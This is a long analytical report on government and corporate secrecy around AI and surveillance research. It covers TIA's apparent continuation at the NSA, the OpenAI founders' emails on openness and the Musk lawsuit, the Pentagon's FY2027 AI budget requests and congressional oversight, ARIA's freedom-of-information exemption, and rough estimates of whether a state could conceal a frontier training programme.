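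In the drafts in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), the Senate barred every federal agency from spending money on TIA research, while the House limited only TIA's deployment. The final text, in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), banned funding for TIA, any successor to it, and the separate components that DARPA had developed. The negotiators also ordered DARPA to close the office in charge immediately and allowed only four of the office's other research projects to continue at DARPA.

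The same provision exempts from the ban a programme, described in the classified annex, of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism. Agencies could deploy these tools only in military operations abroad or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who weren't US citizens. Congress would hardly have needed an exception if the secret programme had nothing in common with TIA, but the public text doesn't show how much the two programmes shared.

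Senator Ron Wyden, who had led the campaign against the programme, said that it "is no more", according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003). The Congressional Research Service (2006) still described it as discontinued three years later.

In National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006), Shane Harris reported that two of TIA's most important parts had moved to a research group at the NSA's headquarters. One was the prototype that tied TIA's tools together, for which the consulting firm Hicks & Associates had won a $19 million contract in 2002. After Congress acted, an executive at the firm told its subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that the project would now be called Basketball. A colleague reminded staff to refer to TIA as terminated. The other part was Genoa II, a set of tools to help analysts anticipate attacks,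 which became Topsail.

Harris relied on unnamed sources to identify the sponsor, but he could check some of the story against public records. A Defense Department document showed Basketball receiving money until September 2004 and described it in the same words as the 2002 contract. An announcement of a $3.7 million Topsail contract in October 2005 repeated the official description of Genoa II almost word for word. Newsweek had also reported, in a passage that SourceWatch reproduces, that TIA's core survived as Topsail. Newsweek's two unnamed officials may have been among Harris's sources, so its report adds only a little corroboration.

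The evidence that some of the work continued is therefore strong, but the evidence about what the NSA did with it is much weaker. Harris's documents don't show that the agency used the tools in its surveillance of Americans' calls and emails, which was causing a scandal at the time. He also reported that the prototype's privacy protections might have been weakened or dropped after the move. If so, the public campaign for privacy helped produce a version with fewer safeguards, under an agency that the public could question much less easily.

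It is less clear that anyone deceived Congress. The negotiators wrote the exception themselves, and cleared legislators could read the annex. But some people in government knew more than others. In February 2006 Wyden asked the director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI whether TIA's projects had moved to other agencies. Both said they didn't know. General Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA until the previous year, asked to answer in closed session. Wyden sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, so he may have known the answer already and wanted it on the public record.

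### Which programmes come to light

TIA is good evidence that scrutiny can push work into secrecy, but the other cases support that claim less well. The Manhattan Project was secret before any legislator asked about it, and Engel's questions made it slightly more open. In the cryptography dispute, journalists, universities and a senator got secrecy orders lifted and a grant approved. They didn't need a clearance because the researchers already had the facts and were free to talk. TIA's contractors, by contrast, had a reason to keep quiet, and a secret budget was available to fund their work.

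Nobody can tell from these cases how often such moves happen. Suppose Congress closes 100 programmes and 5 of them continue in secret. Reporters expose 3 of the 5, but write at length about only 2 of the 95 that stopped, because programmes that end as ordered make less interesting stories. Three of the five well-known cases would then involve secret continuation, which suggests a rate of 60% when the true rate is 5%. The published cases would look the same if 40 programmes had continued and 37 of them had stayed hidden.

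One offshoot of TIA was a market in which people would have bet on future terrorist attacks. Officials told Newsweek that Topsail did not include it, and hardly anyone has since asked what became of it. Topsail was running out of money by early 2006, when a spokesman for the laboratory that managed its contracts said it was being cancelled.

Other secrets may never be revealed. The NSA has sometimes claimed that it invented public-key cryptography before the British did. According to the University of Illinois' *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, one speaker at a 1993 colloquium traced the invention to a memo on nuclear weapons safeguards that President Kennedy signed in 1962. When a researcher requested the memo, a large section of an attachment was blacked out. The claim may be true, or the NSA may just want to have been first.

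A fairer test would begin with every research programme that Congress ended by name over, say, twenty years. Researchers could then look for later contracts with the same companies and the same wording, as Harris did. They would miss classified contracts, so their count of programmes that continued would be a minimum, but the test would also include the programmes that stopped.

A government AI programme would resemble Oak Ridge in its physical scale and GCHQ in how few people might know its methods. Its data centres would need land, electricity and workers, and people living nearby would tell their representatives about the sites. Its training methods might be known to a few dozen people, and its most capable model could be copied onto a handful of drives. Legislators would probably learn that the programme existed, and roughly what it cost, long before they learned what it could do.

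## How the search for money changed OpenAI

OpenAI has drawn its money first from donors, then from investors and then from customers, and it now publishes much less about its methods than it did when it relied on donations. The founders' private emails about these changes became public because co-founder Elon Musk sued the company in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from the court documents and from posts in which OpenAI defended itself. The emails are unusually direct evidence of why a developer changed, but the litigants selected them to support their own cases, and OpenAI blacked out parts of the ones it published.

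### The billion-dollar pledge

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk. Altman thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Under his plan, a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world.

That November another founder, Greg Brockman, sent Musk a draft announcement. Musk replied that $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment and wrote that he would cover whatever others did not provide.

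Musk gave $38 million, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). OpenAI said in March 2024 that other donors had given more than $90 million. The donations total roughly an eighth of the pledge.

In December 2015 Altman drafted an opening paragraph saying that because OpenAI had no financial obligations, it could concentrate on doing good and on "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible". By the same reasoning, taking on financial obligations would put this openness at risk.

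When OpenAI needed tens of millions of dollars rather than billions, it could still turn down a backer's terms. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it computing with a list price of $60 million for $10 million, on the condition that OpenAI try Microsoft's software and "evangelize" it to other developers. Musk wrote that the offer made him feel nauseous. Within days Microsoft had dropped the requirement to promote its software and agreed that either side could leave at any time.

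### Sutskever's case for being less open

The founders had discussed limits on openness before OpenAI existed. In June 2015 Altman expected "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded an email from a critic who thought that open-sourcing AI could make it more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, largely agreed. He argued that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would let someone unscrupulous with enough hardware build the unsafe kind. As AI drew nearer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science",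 and Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Openness was therefore partly a way to hire scientists who wanted to publish, and OpenAI would need it less once it could attract them in other ways.

The founders partly disclosed this view to the press. In March 2016 a fact-checker at Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply, which Musk approved, saying that doing so was the best approach for now, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

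### Computing costs and the fight for control

By mid-2017 OpenAI wanted far more computing power than it had planned for. Sutskever explained why in an update to Musk that June. A large cluster had once let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but not bigger ones, so universities could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of processors, and the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger than before.

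In July he asked to expand from 600 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000. He estimated that over the next year the equipment would cost up to $12 million and running it would cost $5–6 million. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Donors could have covered the first year, but nobody had promised anything close to the amounts needed later.

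OpenAI (2024) says that Musk and the other founders agreed that summer to create a for-profit company, then fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares and the right to appoint four directors, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control". Altman later testified that Musk had once demanded 90%, according to Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026).

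On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him, and admitted that they had let the prospect of making money in two or three years drive their decisions. Musk replied within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman said he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit. In the published emails from that month, nobody discusses whether OpenAI should keep publishing its research.

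Charitable money also may not have run out. Shivon Zilis, a go-between with Musk, recorded two days later that Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman was sure only of a way to raise tens of millions. He also mentioned a possible $100 million from a donor who disliked the for-profit plan but had made no firm commitment.

In January 2018 the founders considered selling digital tokens to the public. The idea worried OpenAI's safety team, and Musk refused to support it. He proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. OpenAI says the merger would have immediately brought a budget of a billion dollars, but that its staff did not want to work at Tesla. Musk left OpenAI's board in February.

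Musk's case for the merger with Tesla drew on an email from Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla. Karpathy wrote that Google could copy any published advance and use it at a larger scale. A lab that could not compete with Google but still did its research in the open might be helping Google "for free". This is the clearest argument in the emails that openness hurts a lab that is short of money. Karpathy was also recommending his own employer as the solution, and Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman with his endorsement.

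### Whether OpenAI asked the government first

On 21 July 2017, after Musk had shared an article about China's ambitions in AI, Brockman sent him a plan in which OpenAI would turn to investors before the government. OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, and in 2018 it would become a for-profit company working on research and hardware. The last step was "Government project (when: ??)". OpenAI blacked out the text that follows.

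Altman seems to have approached American officials in the same year. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, summarises a New Yorker investigation, which reported that Altman told intelligence officials China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and used the claim to press for funding. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, and one official called Altman's account a "sales pitch". Kanchwala reports no formal reply to the funding request.

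PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* describes a more aggressive idea reported in the same investigation. Brockman reportedly suggested that OpenAI could make money by playing world powers against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, who was then OpenAI's policy director and now works for Anthropic, a competitor, compared the scheme to a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to pay because not paying would be dangerous. OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous" and says people only discussed ideas at a high level.

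Altman therefore probably sought government money before OpenAI took its first investors in 2019, though this is not firmly established. The evidence does not show that a refusal led him to turn to investors. The founders were already designing a for-profit company in the summer of 2017, and it is unclear from the reports whether Altman's meeting came before or after that.

Money from an intelligence agency probably would not have kept OpenAI open about its research either, since such agencies can classify the work they pay for. In 2026 the company was considering giving the government 5% of its shares, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Floats Giving Government 5% Share in Company* (2026).

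### Capped profits and Microsoft

By March 2018 Altman was working on a compromise between a charity and an ordinary company. Four or five large corporations would invest, and OpenAI would cap their returns at 50 times what they put in. Zilis noted that the corporations seemed willing "just for access reasons". If she was right, they cared less about profits than about access to technology that others might not see.

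OpenAI announced a company of this kind, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. The draft announcement that Altman sent Musk said OpenAI expected to need many billions of dollars and had not managed to raise that much as a nonprofit. OpenAI LP capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would own anything beyond that.

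The nonprofit's board would control the company, and only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake. Members with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The draft did not mention publishing less. It said OpenAI would concentrate on technology rather than commercial products, although it might license some of its work in the meantime.

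In his covering note, Altman told Musk that a further investment of several billion dollars was under discussion. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Musk and his company xAI now allege that OpenAI licensed technology exclusively to Microsoft and had to buy its computing from Microsoft, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary. No court has ruled on these allegations. Under an exclusive licence, OpenAI would have shared technology with its main investor while keeping it from everyone else.

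Two months after ChatGPT's launch, Kahn (2023) wrote in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that Altman had built the chatbot "with billions from Microsoft". By then OpenAI was selling products, which its 2019 draft had said it was not yet doing.

### GPT-4 and the restructuring

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave the model's scores on many tests. It left out the model's size, training data and training methods, citing both competition and safety.

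The two reasons apply to some omissions more than others. Knowing a model's size helps a rival plan its own training run but does little to help someone misuse the finished product. Withholding training methods could serve both purposes, because a reckless developer and a commercial rival would learn the same things from those methods.

In 2025 OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The legal form does not require the company to publish its research, so the conversion did not by itself reverse the secrecy of 2023.

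### What the court decided

Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit and had enriched themselves. OpenAI replied that his donations carried no such condition and that he had pushed for a for-profit company himself. Musk wanted about $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. He also asked the court to undo the restructuring.

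On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Because the complaint that went to trial was filed in August 2024, the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022 respectively, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. The jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before those dates.

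According to Mondaq, jurors had to skip the remaining questions on the verdict form if they found that the claims were filed too late. Neither the jurors nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose.

Musk promised to appeal, and on 19 May he asked the judge for a final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal before the rest of the case ended. When Mondaq reviewed the case, some time after 10 August, the judge had not granted one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The competition law claims, OpenAI's counterclaims and court-ordered mediation were still going on. The appeal that International Business Times reports is in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

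### Shortage of money or an earlier plan

OpenAI's critics can argue that it became secretive because donations and public money fell short and it had to please investors. The 2016 emails suggest instead that its founders always meant to close their research. The documents give these reasons for publishing less:

| Date | Source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Sutskever | Someone unscrupulous could use shared work to build unsafe AI |
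| March 2016 | Brockman | Some technology might be dangerous |
| January 2018 | Karpathy | Google could copy the work and apply it on a larger scale |
| April 2018 | OpenAI's draft charter | Safety and security |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 report | Competition and safety |

A shortage of money can't be the whole explanation, because Sutskever argued for less openness roughly 18 months before he told Musk how much computing OpenAI would need. When he made that argument, OpenAI had no investors to please, and Musk had just promised to cover any shortfall in a billion-dollar fund.

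But Sutskever and Brockman were talking about holding back dangerous work later, a narrower plan than closing OpenAI's research in general. As late as January 2018, Brockman wanted other researchers to see OpenAI as a provider of public goods that kept its rivals "honest and open" by example. The draft charter, a statement of OpenAI's principles, said that OpenAI published most of its research and expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

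OpenAI did not give competition as a reason for secrecy until 2023, after it had taken investors' money and begun selling its models. The need for money probably explains this commercial secrecy better than the founders' early plans. However, the charter is imperfect evidence of what the founders thought in 2018. Altman was already discussing capped returns with large companies, and OpenAI was unlikely to admit a commercial motive in a public statement of principles.

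Competition with Google would also have given a well-funded charity some reason for secrecy. Before OpenAI was founded or had a budget, Altman wrote in his first email to Musk that he wanted somebody to beat Google. Still, by Karpathy's argument, a laboratory with as many computers as Google would have lost less by publishing than one with fewer.

The selection of published emails makes the early plan look more prominent than it may have been. OpenAI released Sutskever's "less open" email in March 2024 to answer Musk's accusation that it had become a closed subsidiary of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). The narrative in OpenAI's December 2024 post quotes the for-profit step of Brockman's 2017 plan but not the "Government project" that was to follow, which appears only in the reproduced email.

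The founders also left some things out of their emails. In December 2018 Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware but wrote that he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* has no messages between March 2019 and October 2022, and none that discuss the GPT-4 report. Drafts of that report, or OpenAI's correspondence with Microsoft about it, would be better evidence of why OpenAI withheld the details than anything its founders wrote in 2016.

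## What public budgets reveal about government AI work

OpenAI's 2017 plan ended with an undated "Government project". Nine years later, the Pentagon asked Congress for $46 billion to build AI computing infrastructure for the government. The public request gives sums and short explanations even for some programmes whose details are classified. But it shows only what the president wants to spend, and by early December 2026, Congress had not passed a full-year defence budget for 2027.

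### What the Pentagon asked for

The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) gives a total request of $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027. Of this, $1.1 trillion is discretionary money, which Congress provides through annual spending bills. The administration wanted Congress to provide the other $350 billion as one-off "mandatory" money through reconciliation. That second part includes four programmes for AI and drones:

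| Programme | Request | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Buying, running and defending against drones |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Data centres and chips |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | "Disruptive capabilities", with details classified |
| AI Pace Setting Projects | $0.5 billion | Automating work in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance |

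The Pentagon calls at least part of the infrastructure programme the AI Arsenal. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* puts its cost at $29.5 billion, while the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* applies a similar name to the full $46 billion. In the official tables, the $29.5 billion is for equipment under the defence secretary's office. The remaining $16.5 billion is for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks, with $4.2 billion for equipment and $12.3 billion for operations.

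According to the budget documents that DefenseScoop quotes, the AI Arsenal would pay for new data centres at several sites and their first chips and supercomputers. The buildings would be secure enough for the most sensitive intelligence. The Department of War also mentions a "strategic training core", which probably means it intends to train models as well as run them. It doesn't say how large the models would be or who would develop them. A Pentagon official described the AI Arsenal as government-owned, but some of the wider infrastructure money would go to computing that contractors own and operate.

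The drone money is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which the Pentagon launched in late 2025. Scripps News reported a request of nearly $55 billion for the group, compared with $225 million in its first budget. The official tables list $53.6 billion of this under the group's name. The rest may be discretionary money, but neither that nor the $225 million can be confirmed from the mandatory request. A senator quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* used the same two figures. The senator warned that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than its directive on such weapons was designed to handle.

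The jump from $225 million to $53.6 billion exaggerates the growth in AI research. The Department of War calls the $53.6 billion a multi-year investment, so it isn't directly comparable with one year's budget. Most of it would go to hardware and support, including $16.9 billion for uncrewed vehicles, $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for a supply network. Software and controls that let the machines work together would get $4.5 billion, or about 8%. The official tables put the whole sum in a single research line, so the Pentagon's research total would include spending on leased logistics sites.

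Other AI spending is not labeled as AI. Adam Lackey, who works for a company that sells AI planning software to the military, explains in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (2026) that commands usually pay for such software from their operations and maintenance budgets. These budgets also cover training and repairs, and the Iran war had drained them. The White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money in June 2026, but none of it was specifically for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail on what it would buy.

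AI spending is even harder to identify in the military intelligence budget. The reported request for 2027 is about $50 billion, but the Pentagon publishes only the total, so the share for AI could be very large or very small.

### How reconciliation changes scrutiny

The administration chose reconciliation because it expected Democrats to demand more nondefence spending in return for supporting an ordinary spending bill, according to the White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026). Such a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans would need Democratic support. The White House was proposing to cut nondefence spending by $73 billion, or 10%. The Pentagon has also argued that reconciliation gives it more flexibility to make large one-off investments, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

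Reconciliation changes who examines a programme's spending and how often, but it doesn't make the programme secret. The Pentagon published the mandatory request, and it can classify details whichever way Congress supplies the money. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that the appropriations committees control discretionary money, while the budget and armed services committees lead on mandatory defence money. Under reconciliation, the appropriators lose their yearly chance to refuse more money until officials answer their questions. Albert Engel used that power to get his tour of Oak Ridge. The minority party in the Senate also loses its main bargaining power.

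The Pentagon's 2027 request would shift much of its research budget toward mandatory funding. Research accounts that belong to no single military service would receive $156.2 billion, of which 64% would be mandatory, up from 40% in 2026, according to the Department of War.

Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defence appropriations, objected at a hearing on 30 April that mandatory funding "bypasses the annual appropriations process, which is how Congress exercises its oversight responsibility", as quoted in a Cipher Brief opinion column. His examples were missile defence, munitions and space programmes, all of which he supported. Calvert was also defending his own committee's power, but that doesn't make his description of the process wrong.

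The same day, Senator Angus King asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth why a quarter of the defence budget was "essentially a slush fund". Hegseth rejected the label and promised to work with the committee on the "right vehicles" for the money, but didn't explain why the Pentagon needed two of them. At Calvert's hearing, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink promised to be "fully transparent" about both parts of the budget. When Representative Joe Morelle asked whether the split would continue in later years, Meink said he couldn't speak to the administration's strategy.

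Meink's promise gives legislators less power than the annual process does. They can learn from a briefing what an agency is doing, but they can do little to change it if the agency already has several years of money. Annual review can also be superficial. Calvert's hearing covered an Air Force budget of $339 billion and ended after 53 minutes, when only seven of the thirteen members present had asked questions.

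Appropriators in both chambers opposed the plan. MeriTalk reports that the House committee called it "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* opens with a long objection to moving core defence programmes into one-off funding. It also notes that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the defence money in it. These opening objections concern how the administration requested the money, and would apply equally to programmes unrelated to AI. The Senate committee welcomed a "modest improvement" in how promptly officials sent it budget details, and added new reporting requirements.

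### What Congress had approved by December

House appropriators recommended $1 billion for DAWG, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary from its Republican majority, lists an additional $3 billion. Both sums are far below the $53.6 billion request. The Senate figures were provisional because the bill's text, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is a draft from 15 November for the committee to amend and vote on.

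The Senate bill can't fund most of the AI infrastructure programme either. Of the nearly $69 billion the bill moves out of reconciliation, the Senate Appropriations Committee assigns $40.6 billion to multi-year munitions contracts, $9.4 billion to Golden Dome, the president's missile defence project, and $5.7 billion to F-35 fighters. That leaves about $13 billion for everything else the administration had requested as mandatory money, including drones. Even if all of it went to AI infrastructure, the programme would receive less than a third of its $46 billion.

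The Senate bill's total is almost identical to the president's request for the same accounts, so the committee had little room to transfer more programmes. It had to spend less on other things to fit in the ones it did transfer.

None of these sums had become law. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* reported that by 30 November the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate had passed none. Steptoe described the negotiations as deadlocked, partly over the size of the defence budget and money for the Iran war. On 3 December, Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the White House budget office was already preparing for another stopgap, which would run until 31 March 2027. The office asked for exceptions to let some programmes grow during that period. Akin's examples include submarines, Golden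 Dome and NASA's Moon programme, but no AI computing.

A stopgap budget that holds spending at the previous year's levels does little for a new programme. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports that the $4.2 billion request is for a budget line that had no funding in 2025 or 2026.

By mid-November, Congress had not advanced the reconciliation bill that was supposed to pay for the rest, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027*, which cites Breaking Defense. Defense Daily reported that Mitch McConnell, the Republican senator who introduced the defence spending bill, had said it was "safe to conclude" that there would be no third reconciliation bill. Democrats were also due to take control of both chambers in January, and they were unlikely to use reconciliation, which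 needs only a simple majority, to pass Trump's defence plans.

The AI Arsenal was therefore still a proposal. It is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted secure computing on a very large scale, but not that it already had such capacity. The administration chose reconciliation to avoid bargaining with Democrats over an ordinary bill, but this put the money at greater risk because it depended on a second bill that leading members of the administration's own party didn't want.

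### The civilian side

Civilian science gets much less money, but agencies disclose much more about how they spend it. The National Science Foundation, whose budget the president wanted to cut by more than half, publishes the recipient, amount and summary of each grant. It also leads the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which has given researchers access to shared computers, data and models since January 2024. Other agencies and technology companies contribute much of the computing. The pilot publishes a list of the projects it supports, showing who is using the computers and for what.

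In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full version of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The Pentagon's infrastructure request for 2027 was almost eighteen times as much. NAIRR would provide computing power to academics who can't afford their own, while the AI Arsenal would house it in buildings that only people with security clearances can enter.

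The Energy Department's Genesis Mission falls between the two. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to connect the department's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data, and to train AI models for research on them. The department funds much open science, but it also runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The order calls for partnerships with companies and for rules on classification, access and ownership of results. What an outsider can learn could therefore range from a good deal to almost nothing, depending on the project. The order supplied no money, so Congress still has to fund the work.

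The government bodies that test AI models cost far less than any of these. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up the American one, now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain started what is now the AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023. Both examine some companies' models before release, often in confidence. Testing a model costs much less than building one, so these budgets needn't match a developer's, but $10 million wouldn't pay for many specialists at the salaries AI companies offer.

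### Britain's exemption for ARIA

Ministers exempted Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) from freedom of information requests, which almost every other British public body has to answer. Parliament created ARIA in 2022, modelled on America's DARPA, to fund risky research that other agencies might reject, and the government committed £800 million to it. Its AI work includes a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which set out to develop mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely.

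They argued that requests would take too much time at an agency with a small staff. They also wanted the agency to fund projects that would probably fail, without officials worrying about how each failure would look. In Joseph and Poznansky's model, too, managers who expect more blame approve fewer risky projects.

Critics replied that DARPA is subject to America's freedom of information law and was receiving only a few dozen requests a year. British law already lets public bodies refuse requests that would cost too much to answer. Other exemptions protect commercial secrets, national security and research still in progress.

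The workload argument is therefore weak. The argument about failure is better, but DARPA's record counts against it too, since the agency has funded many strange and unsuccessful projects while subject to the American freedom of information law. However, DARPA can classify its most sensitive work, while ARIA mostly funds universities and companies in the open. Nobody can measure the exemption's effect, because there is no otherwise identical agency that has to answer information requests.

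The exemption lets ARIA keep secrets from the public much more than from the rest of the state. ARIA must report to Parliament each year, and the National Audit Office examines its accounts. It also chooses to publish the reasoning behind its programmes and the names of teams it funds. Journalists can send information requests to the universities that receive its money, or to the government department that sponsors it. But they can't demand from ARIA its correspondence with AI companies, its internal criticism of a project, or the proposals it turned down. These records would help show whether an agency had shown favouritism or ignored a warning.

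### Could a state hide a frontier training programme?

The American budget shows that a government can disclose what an AI programme costs while classifying what it does. Hiding the programme's existence would be harder, because training a frontier model takes many chips, a lot of electricity, large buildings and skilled people.

Money would be the easiest part of a secret AI programme to hide. A programme with 100,000 advanced AI chips, about the size of the largest private clusters of 2024, would need 150 megawatts if each chip drew 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. The table gives rough costs for this programme and for one ten times as large.

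| Cost | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking, at $40,000 per chip | $4.0 billion | $40 billion |
| Buildings and power equipment, at $12 million per megawatt | $1.8 billion | $18 billion |
| A year's electricity, at $70 per megawatt-hour | $0.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 1,000 staff, at $500,000 each | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Total if everything is bought in the first year | $6.4 billion | $59.4 billion |
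| Average per year over four years | $2.0 billion | $15.9 billion |

The smaller programme's average yearly cost is about 4% of the reported $50 billion for military intelligence. The United States also publishes a total for its civilian and national intelligence agencies. Together, the two totals came to $106.3 billion in fiscal 2024. The smaller programme would have been about 2% of that, so officials could fund it without cutting much else.

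The larger programme would take about a third of the military intelligence request every year. Buying everything at once would cost more than the whole request. A secret programme meant to match the biggest companies in 2026 would probably need to be nearer this size, because four of them planned more than $700 billion of combined capital spending that year. It would need its own large appropriation, which the legislators cleared to read the classified annex would notice.

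Chips are harder to conceal than money because a few companies design nearly all the most advanced ones and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes most of them. But Nvidia alone sells millions of AI chips a year, so a government could buy 100,000 through a contractor or cloud provider without the purchase standing out in Nvidia's published sales. Some of the supplier's staff would know, but outsiders might not. An order for a million would probably delay other customers' orders, and those customers would ask why. A government that couldn't legally buy American chips, such as China's, would have to smuggle them or use domestic factories, and American officials watch both.

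A 150-megawatt site uses as much electricity as roughly 120,000 American homes. The local utility has to plan for that load years ahead, often with new lines and a substation that regulators must approve. Generating power on site avoids some of the paperwork but requires turbines and a fuel supply, and heat from the turbines shows up in satellite images. The government's best option might be a place that already uses a lot of power, such as a nuclear laboratory or a military base, where another large building would attract less attention.

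Satellites can also photograph the building and its cooling equipment, but the images don't show what the computers inside are doing. The National Security Agency's data centre in Utah is a precedent. Newspapers reported its location, its cost of about $1.5 billion and its 65-megawatt power supply before it opened, but the agency kept the work inside secret.

Hiring might reveal more about a secret AI programme than its budget does. A frontier programme needs experienced researchers, and most of them work for a few companies whose staff know one another. If several dozen left for an unnamed employer, rumours would start. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A halt in publishing would be a less useful clue now, because AI companies have already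 stopped publishing much of their best work. A government could also avoid moving researchers by paying their company to train the model.

A completely hidden programme therefore looks feasible at 100,000 chips and very difficult at a million. It would be simpler to build the computers openly and hide their purpose. At the prices in the table, the $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal would pay for about half a million chips and the buildings to house them. The public would know that these data centres existed and roughly what they cost, but could not easily tell whether they were training a new frontier model, adapting one from a private company, or running software that sorts drone footage.

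The size of a classified budget is poor evidence of a secret AI programme. American intelligence spending rose by $6.7 billion between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024, more than three times the smaller programme's average yearly cost. Satellites, salaries and inflation could account for such a rise, and the published total would look much the same with or without a secret AI programme. A new substation beside a government laboratory, a large chip order with no named customer and a group of researchers who had all left for the same unnamed employer would together be far better evidence.

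## What AI companies publish, sell and hold back

AI companies are easier to observe than secret government programmes because they publish documents, sell models and sometimes announce what an unreleased model has done. Outsiders can count the documents and date the releases, but they rarely learn why a company held something back.

### Transparency scores

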